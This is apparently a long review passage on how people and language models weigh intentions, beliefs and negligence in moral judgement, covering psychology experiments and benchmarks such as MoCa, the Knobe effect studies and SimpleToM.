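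These results don't show how far the presumption extends. Almost anyone would think rescue a likelier reason than murder for diverting a train, and participants could not answer that they didn't know. Levine and colleagues also point out that their participants generally came from stable, non-violent homes, and that people who see more deliberate harm might make the presumption less readily. The finding seems to conflict with people's tendency to see bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. They reply that in studies of that tendency the agent says he doesn't care about the side effect, which gives people evidence of his attitude, whereas Hank says nothing like that.

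The presumption can make test items misleading. The trolley story without a stated aim satisfies the first condition above, since two intentions fit the text, but nearly everyone gives the same answer. If a researcher added a clue that Hank meant well, 98% of readers might get the item right, but almost all of them would have done so without the clue. Telling readers that Hank's aim was good didn't change the percentage who chose the good aim, whereas telling them it was bad lowered that percentage by 66 points. The best test of whether readers use a clue is therefore one where the clue contradicts what they would otherwise assume.

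The table also shows that readers don't always attribute a stated intention to the character. In the first experiment, a third of the people who had learned that Hank wanted to kill said he had acted to save. The formula for the measured effect of intention can correct for this. The share of participants who perceived a harmful intention was 67% when they had learned that the aim was bad and 2% when they had learned that it was good, so the measured effect is about 0.65*w* rather than *w*. The percentage who judged the act permissible differed by 29 points between these two groups, so *w* would be about 29 / 0.65, or 44 points. This correction takes the participants' answers about Hank's aim at face value. Some of those who chose "to save" may have understood what they had read but doubted that anyone would do such a thing for that reason.

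### Do readers look for a mental state that nobody mentions?

Participants in these experiments had to say what the agent wanted, so their answers don't show whether readers think about an agent's mind when no one asks. Young and Saxe's 2009 brain-imaging study addresses this question, though for beliefs rather than intentions. They scanned 14 Harvard undergraduates reading about actions such as a daycare worker serving meat to children. After 12 seconds, a further fact appeared that was either morally relevant (e.g. the meat was unsafe to eat) or irrelevant (e.g. the meat came from the local market). The stories did not mention what the agents believed. To make sure that participants read the last sentence, Young and Saxe asked them whether a statement about it was true or false. They did not ask for moral verdicts.

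Young and Saxe looked again at the right temporo-parietal junction, a region they had linked to thinking about beliefs. While participants read the final fact, the region's response averaged 0.26% above the resting level if the fact was morally relevant and 0.06% if it wasn't. The response did not differ detectably between harmful and harmless outcomes. Young and Saxe conclude that morally relevant facts lead readers to wonder what the agent believed, even when the outcome is harmless.

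In a second experiment, 14 other students read the same stories, but before the final fact the narrator stated whether the agent believed the action would cause harm. Morally relevant facts again produced a larger response than irrelevant ones (0.17% against 0.02%). The response to harmful outcomes was only 0.06%, reliably lower than the response to harmless ones. It was also lower than in the first experiment, when participants did not know the agent's belief. One explanation is that readers who discover the meat was unsafe have more to work out if they don't already know what the worker thought. Young and Saxe themselves suggest that a vivid bad outcome competes for attention with a belief the reader has already learned.

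The two experiments make it plausible that readers try to fill in missing beliefs, but they don't show what the readers concluded. A student might have decided that the daycare worker knew about the meat, decided that he didn't, or wondered about it without reaching an answer. Young and Saxe acknowledge that the region might have been responding to thoughts about the victims' minds instead, and that reverse inference, deducing what people are thinking from which part of the brain is active, is generally weak. They relied on it because they doubted that asking readers questions would work. People usually mention what the agent thought or wanted when they explain any behaviour, moral or not, so their explanations wouldn't show that moral facts had prompted them to consider the agent's mind.

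Readers who do try to infer the missing mental state often treat the outcome as evidence of it, which distorts the measured effect of outcome. Kupfer and colleagues call this "backwards inference". Their review describes several other influences on judgements of intention. In one study, people judged selfish individuals to have acted more intentionally than unselfish ones who did the same thing. In another, participants attributed more intention to wrongdoers from a rival political or racial group than to wrongdoers from their own, despite having identical information.

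Backwards inference, which makes a harmful outcome look intended, and the good intention prior, which makes it look like a side effect, may apply to different stories. Hank's act kills someone but also saves people, so readers can infer that he meant to save them. If a story mentions only a death, readers have no such goal to infer, and the death may be their best evidence of what the character intended.

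Kupfer and colleagues note that most experiments on how much people care about intention use simple, easily interpreted materials, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous. Inferring a mental state takes effort, so they expect mental states to influence judgements less outside the laboratory.

### Negligence

A story can state the agent's intention completely and still leave readers to infer whether the agent was negligent, which affects their verdict. Negligence is a failure to take the care that one should have taken. In the accidental-harm version of the coffee story, Grace clearly means no harm, but readers may still think she should have checked the powder.

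When a story doesn't say whether a character was careful, readers tend to assume the character was careless. Nobes and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a story about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves where children may be hiding. Participants who were told nothing about how carefully she drove rated her just as negligent as did participants who were told she was negligent. People seem much more willing to assume that others mean well than that they are being careful.

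The assumption grows stronger when the outcome is bad, as the Garmess experiment shows. In half the stories Drake was a burglar, and in the other half he was Garmess's daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess had never met. Garmess had no way of knowing which. Participants still gave him 2.0 points more punishment on the 11-point scale for killing the boyfriend, and rated him more negligent.

Nobes and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. About 1.7 of the 2.0 points passed through perceived negligence, and the remaining direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Only 0.02 points passed through perceived intention. Learning that the victim was innocent changed how careful participants thought Garmess had been, but hardly affected what they thought he had meant to do. Similarly, 1.55 of the 1.76-point difference in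 wrongness ratings passed through perceived negligence.

This analysis can't show whether people judged Garmess negligent before or after they condemned him. Alicke and his colleagues hold that people condemn an agent as soon as they learn of a bad outcome, then describe him as negligent to justify it. The ratings would look much the same in either order. Nobes and colleagues try to settle the question with a second experiment, in which 241 people read a version where Garmess was unarmed, carried a bat or carried a gun. The unarmed Garmess only calls out, which startles Drake on the stairs. If Drake is the boyfriend, he falls and dies, and if he is a burglar, he runs off unhurt. If bad outcomes produce condemnation directly, people should blame the unarmed Garmess more when the boyfriend dies, even though Garmess did nothing careless. The outcome made no reliable difference to blame, wrongness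 or punishment when Garmess was unarmed, but it made a large difference when he had a weapon.

That is good evidence against a simple bias towards condemning whoever is involved in a bad outcome, though only about 80 people read the unarmed version, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also shows that negligence alone doesn't explain the punishments. When Garmess had a weapon but the burglar escaped unharmed, participants rated Garmess as negligent but gave him little or no punishment. Most participants punished him severely only if they thought he had been careless and somebody had died.

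People may judge an accidental harm severely because they think it was negligent, which makes it hard to tell how much they care about intention. Nobes and colleagues discuss research in which the Yasawan people of Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than failed attempts to harm. The original researchers inferred that Yasawans judge more by outcomes than by intentions. But in one of the stories a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face, and Yasawan participants may have thought that he should have looked where he was going. If so, they did consider his state of mind, specifically his carelessness. The researchers didn't ask about negligence, so we can't tell which interpretation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the accidental-harm findings for autistic adults and institutionalised adolescents, and would apply to a language model's ratings if it judged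 accidental harm severely.

A writer can remove most of the ambiguity by stating what precautions the agent took. For example, Grace might read a "sugar" label and check with the factory guide, who confirms it. If readers still blame her when her co-worker dies, it is harder to attribute their blame to a belief that she was careless.

### Children who know what was meant

Correctly identifying an intention doesn't ensure that a reader will use it. Ochoa, Rodini and Moses demonstrated this with four- and five-year-olds in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*. In one of their stories, a boy, Bobby, finds a kitten in one container and a skunk in another. In one version, he announces that he wants to make his friend Jacob happy by giving him the kitten. In another, he says he wants to upset Jacob by giving him the skunk. The animals swap places while Bobby is away,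 so he gives Jacob the wrong one.

In the coffee story, the narrator usually states what Grace believes, and readers infer her aim. Bobby's story reverses this. Bobby states his own aim, and the children have to infer what he believes from the fact that he missed the swap. They have no reason to doubt him, since he announces his aim before anything goes wrong and even admits to a nasty one.

Ochoa and colleagues asked each child what Bobby thought was in the container, whether he was being nice, mean or just okay, and whether he should get a treat, get in trouble or get nothing. In the first study, with 64 children, five-year-olds who understood the false belief rated a well-meaning Bobby as nicer than a spiteful one, even though the well-meaning Bobby had delivered a skunk. Four-year-olds who understood it did not reliably do so. In a second study, they simplified the stories and asked what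 the agent was trying to be, and four-year-olds who understood the false belief also answered according to the intention.

When deciding on punishment, however, the children in both studies did not reliably vary treats and trouble according to what the agent had meant to do, whereas 42 adults in the second study did. A preference for giving nothing doesn't fully explain the children's difficulty. Ochoa and colleagues also scored the answers leniently, accepting "nothing" for both kinds of agent and counting only a treat for a spiteful agent or trouble for a well-meaning one as wrong. Under this scoring, between 48% and 53% of the children in each group of the second study gave acceptable answers to both of the stories they heard, compared with the 44% expected if they had picked at random.

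Among the children who misunderstood the false belief and explained their choice of punishment or reward by mentioning a mental state, 58% mentioned one that contradicted the story. Some seemed to think that a well-meaning agent had known about the skunk, and so must have been mean and deserved to get in trouble. Such a child misread the intention before choosing a punishment, although the punishment alone would suggest that she cared only about the outcome. Of the children who understood the false belief and mentioned a mental state, 85% described it accurately.

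In the first study, the children also heard stories in which Bobby saw the swap and handed over the animal he intended to, and here they did assign treats and trouble according to his intention. Ochoa and colleagues take this as a sign that children of this age have a basic understanding of why intention matters to punishment. But in these stories a well-meaning Bobby delivers a kitten and a spiteful one delivers a skunk, so children who considered only what Jacob received would give the same answers.

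Stating the aim may also have helped the children to identify it. In a 2011 study by Melanie Killen and colleagues, a boy who is helping to tidy up throws away a paper bag without knowing that it contains another child's cupcake. The children had to assume that he wouldn't have thrown it away if he had known. Most of the five-year-olds understood his mistake, but they rated his intention as neutral, and only children of seven or eight rated it as good. Ochoa's five-year-olds didn't have to make that assumption because Bobby announced his aim, and they recognised a good intention about two years earlier than the children in Killen's study. The two studies also used different stories and questions, so the announcement may explain only part of the gap.

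## What language models do when the intention is stated

No published study appears to have given language models all four versions of stories like Grace's and compared their verdicts on accidental and attempted harm. Some studies vary what the agent knew but always have the story end badly. Others vary only the outcome, or keep the agent's attitude fixed and ask whether he acted intentionally. Much of this work used models from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

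### Responsibility and blame in 32 models

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, come closest to the full design. They asked 32 models to rate how responsible a person was for a bad event and how much blame the person deserved, each as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Some stories follow templates from classic psychology experiments, and others condense posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two psychology experts independently answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the 7,639 on which the experts agreed.

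In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning building A. The platoon leader and the soldier under him both know, but the platoon leader picks A anyway and the strike injures the workers. The narrator states what each of the three knew, so a model doesn't have to infer it. But as with Matilda at the swimming pool, the text doesn't say whether the platoon leader wanted anyone to get hurt.

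Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts more than any other model, choosing the same answer 58% of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. It did somewhat better at putting the people in a story in the experts' order, with a rank correlation of 0.627, where 1 means the same order every time. A model can disagree with the experts about the level of blame without having misunderstood what anyone knew. For example, a model that answers "high" whenever the experts answer "medium" will get those questions wrong but may still rank the general below the platoon leader.

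Every story ends in harm, so the study can compare accidental harm with intentional harm but does not test attempted harm. Leaving out harmless outcomes could also change the size of the effect, because in Ye and colleagues' ratings a harmful belief added much less condemnation when somebody was harmed than when nobody was.

Yu and colleagues also use "intention" in a different sense, in which an agent has an intention if she performs the action deliberately, whatever result she has in mind. By that definition, Grace has the same intention in all four versions of the coffee story, because she always means to put the powder in the cup. The versions differ in something closer to what Yu and colleagues call "foreknowledge", which an agent has if she knew what would happen or should have foreseen it. That definition puts a poisoner in the same category as someone who carelessly failed to read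 a label.

The difference affects how to read their second set of results, which come from the hidden states of five smaller models. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell, from the hidden state just before the model's answer, whether the agent in the story had a given property. Guessing would be right half the time. For intention, the classifiers approached 90% accuracy in the three larger models. They were less accurate for foreknowledge, particularly in the two smallest models.

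The researchers then pushed the hidden state in the direction that a classifier associated with, for example, more or less intention, and checked whether the model's answer moved up or down the four-step scale to match. At 60% or 80% of the way through the network, changing intention moved judgements of both responsibility and blame as predicted in all five models. Changing foreknowledge moved both judgements in the two Llama models but only responsibility in the two Qwen models. The evidence is therefore strongest for deliberate action, which never varies in the coffee story, and less consistent for knowledge, which does vary there.

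Even the result for deliberate action could have come from a direction that mostly represented "this person is to blame". The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and the classifiers used the hidden state just before the answer, which may already have contained the verdict. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues removed from each direction whatever it shared with the classifiers for the other properties, and they also ran the analysis at earlier points in the text. Removing the shared part helps only if blame is part of what the properties have in common.

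### Labelling a mental state and using it

An earlier project, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), asked models both to label a mental state in a story and to judge the story. The researchers collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them, the question was whether a person or event caused an outcome. In the other 62, which were moral dilemmas, it was whether an act was permissible. The researchers also collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people and compared them with the models' answers.

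Some of the causal stories vary whether the agent was aware that she was breaking a rule or doing something abnormal. Human annotators picked out the passages that showed this, and the researchers asked models to label each passage after giving them a few instructions and examples. One GPT-3.5 model labelled 97.2% of the 43 passages correctly, and a much smaller GPT-3 model managed 88.8%. Always choosing the commoner label would have scored 53.5%. Yet when the same GPT-3.5 model judged the causal stories themselves, it agreed with people on only 37.8% of them. (The comparison had three categories, because the researchers counted a story as ambiguous if it split people roughly evenly.)

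The five-year-olds who pass false-belief tests and still judge by outcomes seem to have an application gap, in which they name the mental state correctly when asked but give a verdict that doesn't use it. The *MoCa* results look like the same gap in language models but don't establish it, for three reasons. First, the annotators had already found the relevant passage, which a model judging the whole story must do for itself. Second, the 37.8% covers all of the causal stories, including many in which nobody's awareness is at issue. Third, a judgement about what caused an outcome isn't a moral verdict.

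A smaller check in the same project better shows why models and people disagreed. Nie and colleagues took 20 stories on which each of four models had differed from people, had the model explain its answer, and looked for explanations that got the facts of the story wrong. The weakest model made such errors in 11 of its 20 explanations, and GPT-4 in none. GPT-4 therefore probably disagreed with people because of how it judged the facts. However, a model's later explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the check shows only that GPT-4 could restate the story accurately.

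The 62 moral dilemmas did not include awareness as a factor. The factor closest to intention was whether the harm was a means to a good result or a side effect of achieving it, which readers can use to infer whether the agent intended the harm. The GPT-3.5 model labelled this factor correctly in only 57.9% of passages, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) asked newer models directly whether the agent intended the harm in similar dilemmas. In *MoCa*, models were much better at labelling a mental state that the text stated than a causal role that they had to infer.

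### A stated motive and a changed outcome

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b. They usually collected 100 responses from each model. One experiment varied the motive behind a deception and stated that motive outright.

In one of the experiment's stories, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor knows the son has died in an accident but wants her to believe he is fine. In the first version, the doctor is busy and doesn't want to spend time comforting an upset patient. In the second, he wants her to die peacefully. A third version replaces the doctor with the woman's sister, who knows that bad news would kill her. The designer expected people to call the deception forbidden in the first version, permissible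 in the second and obligatory in the third, and most people did.

GPT-4's average answers to the nine versions of three such stories correlated with people's at 0.96. For the forbidden and permissible versions, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, while 10% to 40% of people gave a different one, depending on the version. GPT-4 was less likely than people to call a deception obligatory. Gemini Pro's answers had a lower correlation with people's, at 0.82, and the other two models mostly failed to answer in the required format.

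The doctor's motive may not explain why GPT-4's verdict changed between the first two versions. He means to deceive the woman in both, but his motive is not the only difference between them. In the first, she would certainly want to know the truth, and in the second, she will die within the hour. GPT-4 may have responded to what she wanted or to how much the truth could still help her. To isolate the motive, a researcher would have to keep those details the same and change only the doctor's reason for lying.

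Two of the other experiments keep the agent the same and change only the outcome. In the first, models and people estimated how likely a bad outcome was, then learned whether it had occurred. They rated the agent's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment, and how much reason the agent had to expect the bad outcome. Among people, learning that the bad outcome had occurred raised the ratings by at most 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the increases ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. These increases are large partly because a model's answers vary little between runs, and a small spread makes any difference look large when measured in standard deviations.

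The second experiment showed each model the good and bad outcomes together. GPT-4's ratings of recklessness, negligence and the agent's reasons no longer differed reliably between the outcomes, but it still assigned more blame and punishment when the outcome was bad. Its earlier judgements of what the agent should have expected seem to have depended on hindsight. A researcher who showed GPT-4 only one version of the accidental-harm story could therefore mistake a change in how it judged the agent's mind for a direct reaction to the death, the same confusion the Garmess experiments revealed in people.

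### The Knobe effect

Readers can disagree about whether an agent acted intentionally even when a story states what he knows, wants and cares about. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in 2003 with a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. A second version replaces "harm" with "help", so the chairman doesn't care about helping the environment, and the environment benefits.

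Of the people who read the harmful version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the helpful version said he had helped it intentionally. Larger replications have since found this asymmetry, known as the Knobe effect.

Almeida and colleagues gave both versions to their four models. In their valid responses, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional. Llama 2 showed a smaller but still reliable difference. The models first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, as people had, so they may have called the harm intentional to match the blame they had just given. Claude 2.1's responses are some evidence against this, because its blame and praise ratings differed much less between the two versions than the other models' did, but its answers about intention split as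 completely as those of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

The story is also famous, so the models' training data probably included discussions of it. Their complete agreement may therefore come from having memorised the textbook result and applying it as a rule without exceptions.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the effect means in people. Some think that moral disapproval distorts people's use of a non-moral concept. Knobe has argued that the effect isn't a bias. Levine and colleagues remark that an agent who says he doesn't care about a side effect has given evidence of his attitude, which suggests a third possibility. The chairman uses the same words in both versions, but he may reveal a worse attitude in the harm version, because it is callous not to care about a harm one is about to cause and merely businesslike not to care about an incidental benefit.

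Whichever explanation is right, "Did he do it intentionally?" is a different question from "What was he trying to do?" The chairman is trying to make money in both versions. Suppose a researcher used the first question to check whether readers understood his aim, and marked "not intentional" as the right answer for both versions. The people in Knobe's experiment would score 18% on the harmful version and 77% on the helpful one, an average of 47.5%. GPT-4 would score 0% and 100%, an average of 50%. Both averages are close to what guessing would produce, even though the chairman states his aim and hardly anyone could have missed it.

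### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then fine-tune it, usually to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked which stage produces the Knobe effect.

The study used 80 short scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, a man named Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. The text states that he knew it would kill babies and did not care at all about that effect. The model then rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The table shows the average ratings for four of the models.

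| | Pretrained: bad effect | Pretrained: good effect | Gap | Fine-tuned: bad effect | Fine-tuned: good effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people in an earlier study rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. The researchers rightly treat this as only a rough reference point, because the group was small and saw a quarter of the scenarios. The 283 ratings from each model also aren't comparable to ratings from 283 people, since they all come from the same system.

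Fine-tuning widened the gap between the intentionality ratings for bad and good side effects (the Knobe effect) in every model. The first three models became readier to call any foreseen side effect intentional, especially a bad one. Llama's ratings rose from 5.35 to 6.55 for good side effects and from 5.59 to 8.15 for bad ones. Only the largest Gemma model rated good side effects as less intentional than before.

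Raimondi and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes a model to human asymmetries, but that the model applies them consistently only after fine-tuning. Alternatively, because pretrained models are often bad at following instructions, they may have given numbers that depended little on the question. That would produce almost no gap and averages near the middle of the scale, where most of the pretrained averages lie. The near-zero gaps are therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model judges good and bad side effects alike.

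The researchers also tried to remove the effect. They ran each scenario through both versions of a model, then passed the pretrained version's hidden state at one layer through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned version. At the best layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in the smaller Gemma model. They conclude that the bias is in a specific set of layers. But the swap also discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that layer, so it may remove much more than one bias. Although the altered models lost only about 1% on average across four general benchmarks, Mistral fell from 56% to 46% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its pretrained version scored 43%.

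The scenarios test the effect of a side effect's value, so they hold the agent's knowledge and indifference constant. They can't show how a model's rating would change if Bill had wanted the babies to die or hadn't known the gadget was dangerous. They do show that stating an attitude doesn't determine whether a fine-tuned model will call the result intentional.

### Responding to words

A model's verdict might change with the stated intention because the model responds to particular words. A system that added a point of condemnation for each alarming word in the condensed coffee story would give the no-harm version zero points, the accidental-harm version two (for "poison" and "dies") and the attempted-harm version two (for "toxic" on the label and again in Grace's thoughts). It would condemn attempted harm although nobody gets hurt, which could be mistaken for concern about intentions.

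A system that scored stories by their alarming words could be detected because it would rate accidental and attempted harm the same, while most people think attempted harm is worse. A system that also gave extra points for alarming words after "thinks" would be harder to detect, because it could rate attempted harm as worse without any concept of thinking.

There is considerable evidence that models respond to wording more than meaning, though little of it concerns intention. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to moral questions can depend on whether the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this invalidates earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements. A labelling effect wouldn't necessarily create a false difference between judgements of harmful and harmless intentions, because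 the labels can stay the same in every version of the story, but it could change how large the difference appears.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a more specific weakness in GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. The models' ratings mirrored people's on 30 existing moral scenarios, but small rewordings that changed the meaning shifted people's ratings much more than the models'. For example, people considered it far less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. People also approved of traps for rats but disapproved of traps for stray cats. The paper attributes the models' weakness to generalising from how similar texts are in wording rather than in meaning.

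If that is right, models should respond too weakly to a change in stated belief. "Grace thinks the powder is sugar" and "Grace thinks the powder is toxic" differ by one word, as do "rightfully convicted" and "wrongfully convicted". The imaginary word-counter, by contrast, responds too strongly. Sensitivity to wording could therefore make a model seem to give intentions less or more weight than it would if it tracked the meaning. Three of the models given the chairman story changed their answers completely when "harm" became "help", but both versions of the story, and the usual answers, have been in print for two decades, so a new story would be a better test.

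In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models were also more inclined to blame narrators who described the same conflict in more self-critical language. Self-justifying language tended to increase blame too. The share of verdicts that changed under rewording ranged from 8.9% when a model had originally blamed the other person to 54.0% when it had blamed nobody.

Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a confession is stronger evidence than a denial. Judgements of accidental harm may be especially sensitive to rewording, because "nobody was at fault" is a natural verdict in such cases and the one models changed most often.

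*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that finding a component inside a model that changes its moral answer doesn't establish what the component responds to. It might respond to moral content, to any judgement about how people should behave, or only to a cue word in the prompt. The study covers 14 models with publicly available weights. It uses comparison sentences about matters such as etiquette and prudence, which call for a judgement but have little moral content. Annotators gave these an average moral rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.8 for the moral sentences.

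The same question applies to the hidden-state directions that Yu and colleagues found, although none of this is about intention in particular. Their foreknowledge direction could represent what a character knows, or it could respond to words such as "knows" and "unaware" wherever they occur. They compared their classifiers with a version that used only the story's word counts. In the three larger models, the classifiers using hidden states did better at most layers, so those models represented something more than vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra information is about minds or about which name stands next to which verb.

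### When mentioning an intention makes it matter

The second rival explanation is that a model understands the sentence about what Grace thinks, but gives her belief so much weight because the narrator chose to mention it. In an 86-word story, a whole sentence about a character's belief is a strong hint that the belief is important.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists perceived intentionality among several contextual factors that change how severely people judge an act, along with whether the harm is caused directly or indirectly. If a model's verdict shifted by a similar amount whenever a story drew attention to any of these factors, a shift after a sentence about intention would be little evidence that the model responds to intention in particular.

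*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant material to moral questions and found that models' answers shifted in similar ways. Negative material in particular made models choose less moral actions and disapprove more of other people's behaviour. The study suggests that models may have trouble picking out what matters morally. It compares this result with findings that minor features of a situation can greatly change people's moral judgements too.

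This explanation only partly undermines the two-by-two design. All four versions of the coffee story mention Grace's belief, so the mention alone can't explain why a model's judgement differs when she thinks the powder is toxic rather than sugar. It can, however, make that difference larger than it would be in a story that left her belief implicit. In the notation used earlier, *w* would be a real effect of intention but would overstate the weight the model gives to intentions that aren't pointed out.

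The distractor results raise a further problem that equal mention doesn't solve. "Toxic" is an unpleasant word, unlike "sugar". If unpleasant material makes a model more disapproving whether or not it's relevant, part of the difference between the two versions could remain even if the sentence were about a container Grace never touches.

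## What language models do when the mental state is left unstated

If a story has no sentence about what a character thinks, a model has to infer her mental state rather than react to the words of that sentence. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built *SimpleToM*, a benchmark of such short stories. For each story, they ask a model what a character knows, what she will do next and whether what she did was reasonable, so they can check whether a model that judges her wrongly is also wrong about what she knows.

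### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and takes it to the till. The three questions are:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary pays for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

A reader who realises that shoppers can't see inside a closed can will answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould, that she will pay and that paying is reasonable.

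Every story has two sentences. The first gives a fact that the character is unlikely to know, and the second describes what she does. Gu and colleagues avoided verbs such as "notice" or "believe" to convey her ignorance, because a model could match "does not notice" with "unaware" without understanding either. A story can still state somebody else's mental state, as in one where a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance but recommends it to an athlete to earn a commission. The reader has to infer only that the athlete doesn't know.

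Four language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about ten kinds of situation, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods and misconduct that nobody saw. Three annotators checked each story, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three approved.

SimpleToM tests whether models can infer what a character is aware of, rather than what she intends. Mary's story wouldn't qualify as an inference item, which requires at least two plausible intentions, because anyone who takes a can to the till means to buy it. The benchmark also doesn't test blame. It asks whether behaviour is reasonable, and buying mouldy crisps on purpose would be foolish without wronging anyone.

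The nearest equivalent in the coffee story is accidental harm, where Grace doesn't know that the powder is poison. Gu and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they think the ability matters. They imagine an AI judge that convicts a woman of killing her husband with contaminated carrots, although she could not have known about the bacteria. The benchmark has no questions about guilt.

### Results by model

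The paper first appeared in 2024, and its results now cover 21 models, up to GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ten of these models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
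| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The larger models nearly always identified the character as unaware, but many then predicted that she would act on the fact she didn't know, and most judged her unreasonable for not doing so. Claude-3-Opus scored 9.6% on judgement, far below chance, which means it judged about nine in ten of these characters unreasonable. The last four models in the table, which reason at length before answering, did better on judgement, but setting o1 to reason harder raised its score only from 32.5% to 33.3%.

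This looks like the application gap, and it is better evidence than the *MoCa* results because all three questions are about the same story. Gu and colleagues also collected human answers to 150 questions about 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less than the models' did from awareness to judgement, so the questions don't seem to be inherently confusing.

A weakness of the benchmark, however, is that the character is unaware in every story, so the right answers are always that she doesn't know, that she will act accordingly and that this is reasonable. A model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model may have had a stronger bias towards answering "no". The strongest models probably infer what Mary knows, but their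 awareness scores can't prove it.

The judgement scores are ambiguous for a similar reason. A model that disapproved whenever a story mentioned mould or a snake would score close to zero, whatever it thought the character knew. This is a real possibility, given the earlier finding that models disapprove more when the material is unpleasant. To estimate *w*, the weight a model gives to awareness, a researcher would need a second version of each story in which the character does know.

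Gu and colleagues explain that they left out stories in which the character knows the truth because a model can predict her behaviour in them from the facts alone. That is true of a single story, but a model that always gives the same answer would fail one of the two versions if it were tested both on a story where she knows the truth and on the same story where she doesn't.

The wording of the judgement question may also mislead models. The full question describes Mary as paying for the crisps and not reporting the mould. Mentioning the alternative, reporting the mould, could suggest that she knew about it and decided to ignore it. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings, including whether the character was wrong to act as she did, and none of the three models they tested scored above 30% on any of them. But every rewording they list still mentions the alternative.

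### Reminding a model of its own answer

One experiment in *SimpleToM* comes close to comparing stated with unstated mental states. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgement. If a model had answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, that answer would be in the prompt when it judged her.

Behaviour scores rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o, from 58.2% to 89.5% for Llama-3.1-405B and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The table shows the judgement scores for the same three models and the effect of other kinds of help.

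| Help given before the judgement question | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o | Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 15.3 | 24.9 |
| Reminder of the model's own awareness answer | 25.8 | 42.2 | 84.1 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 35.2 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| The same instruction, plus advice to consider who is aware of what | 79.9 | 86.7 | 77.8 |
| Both the reminder and the instruction with advice | 90.7 | 94.7 | 96.5 |

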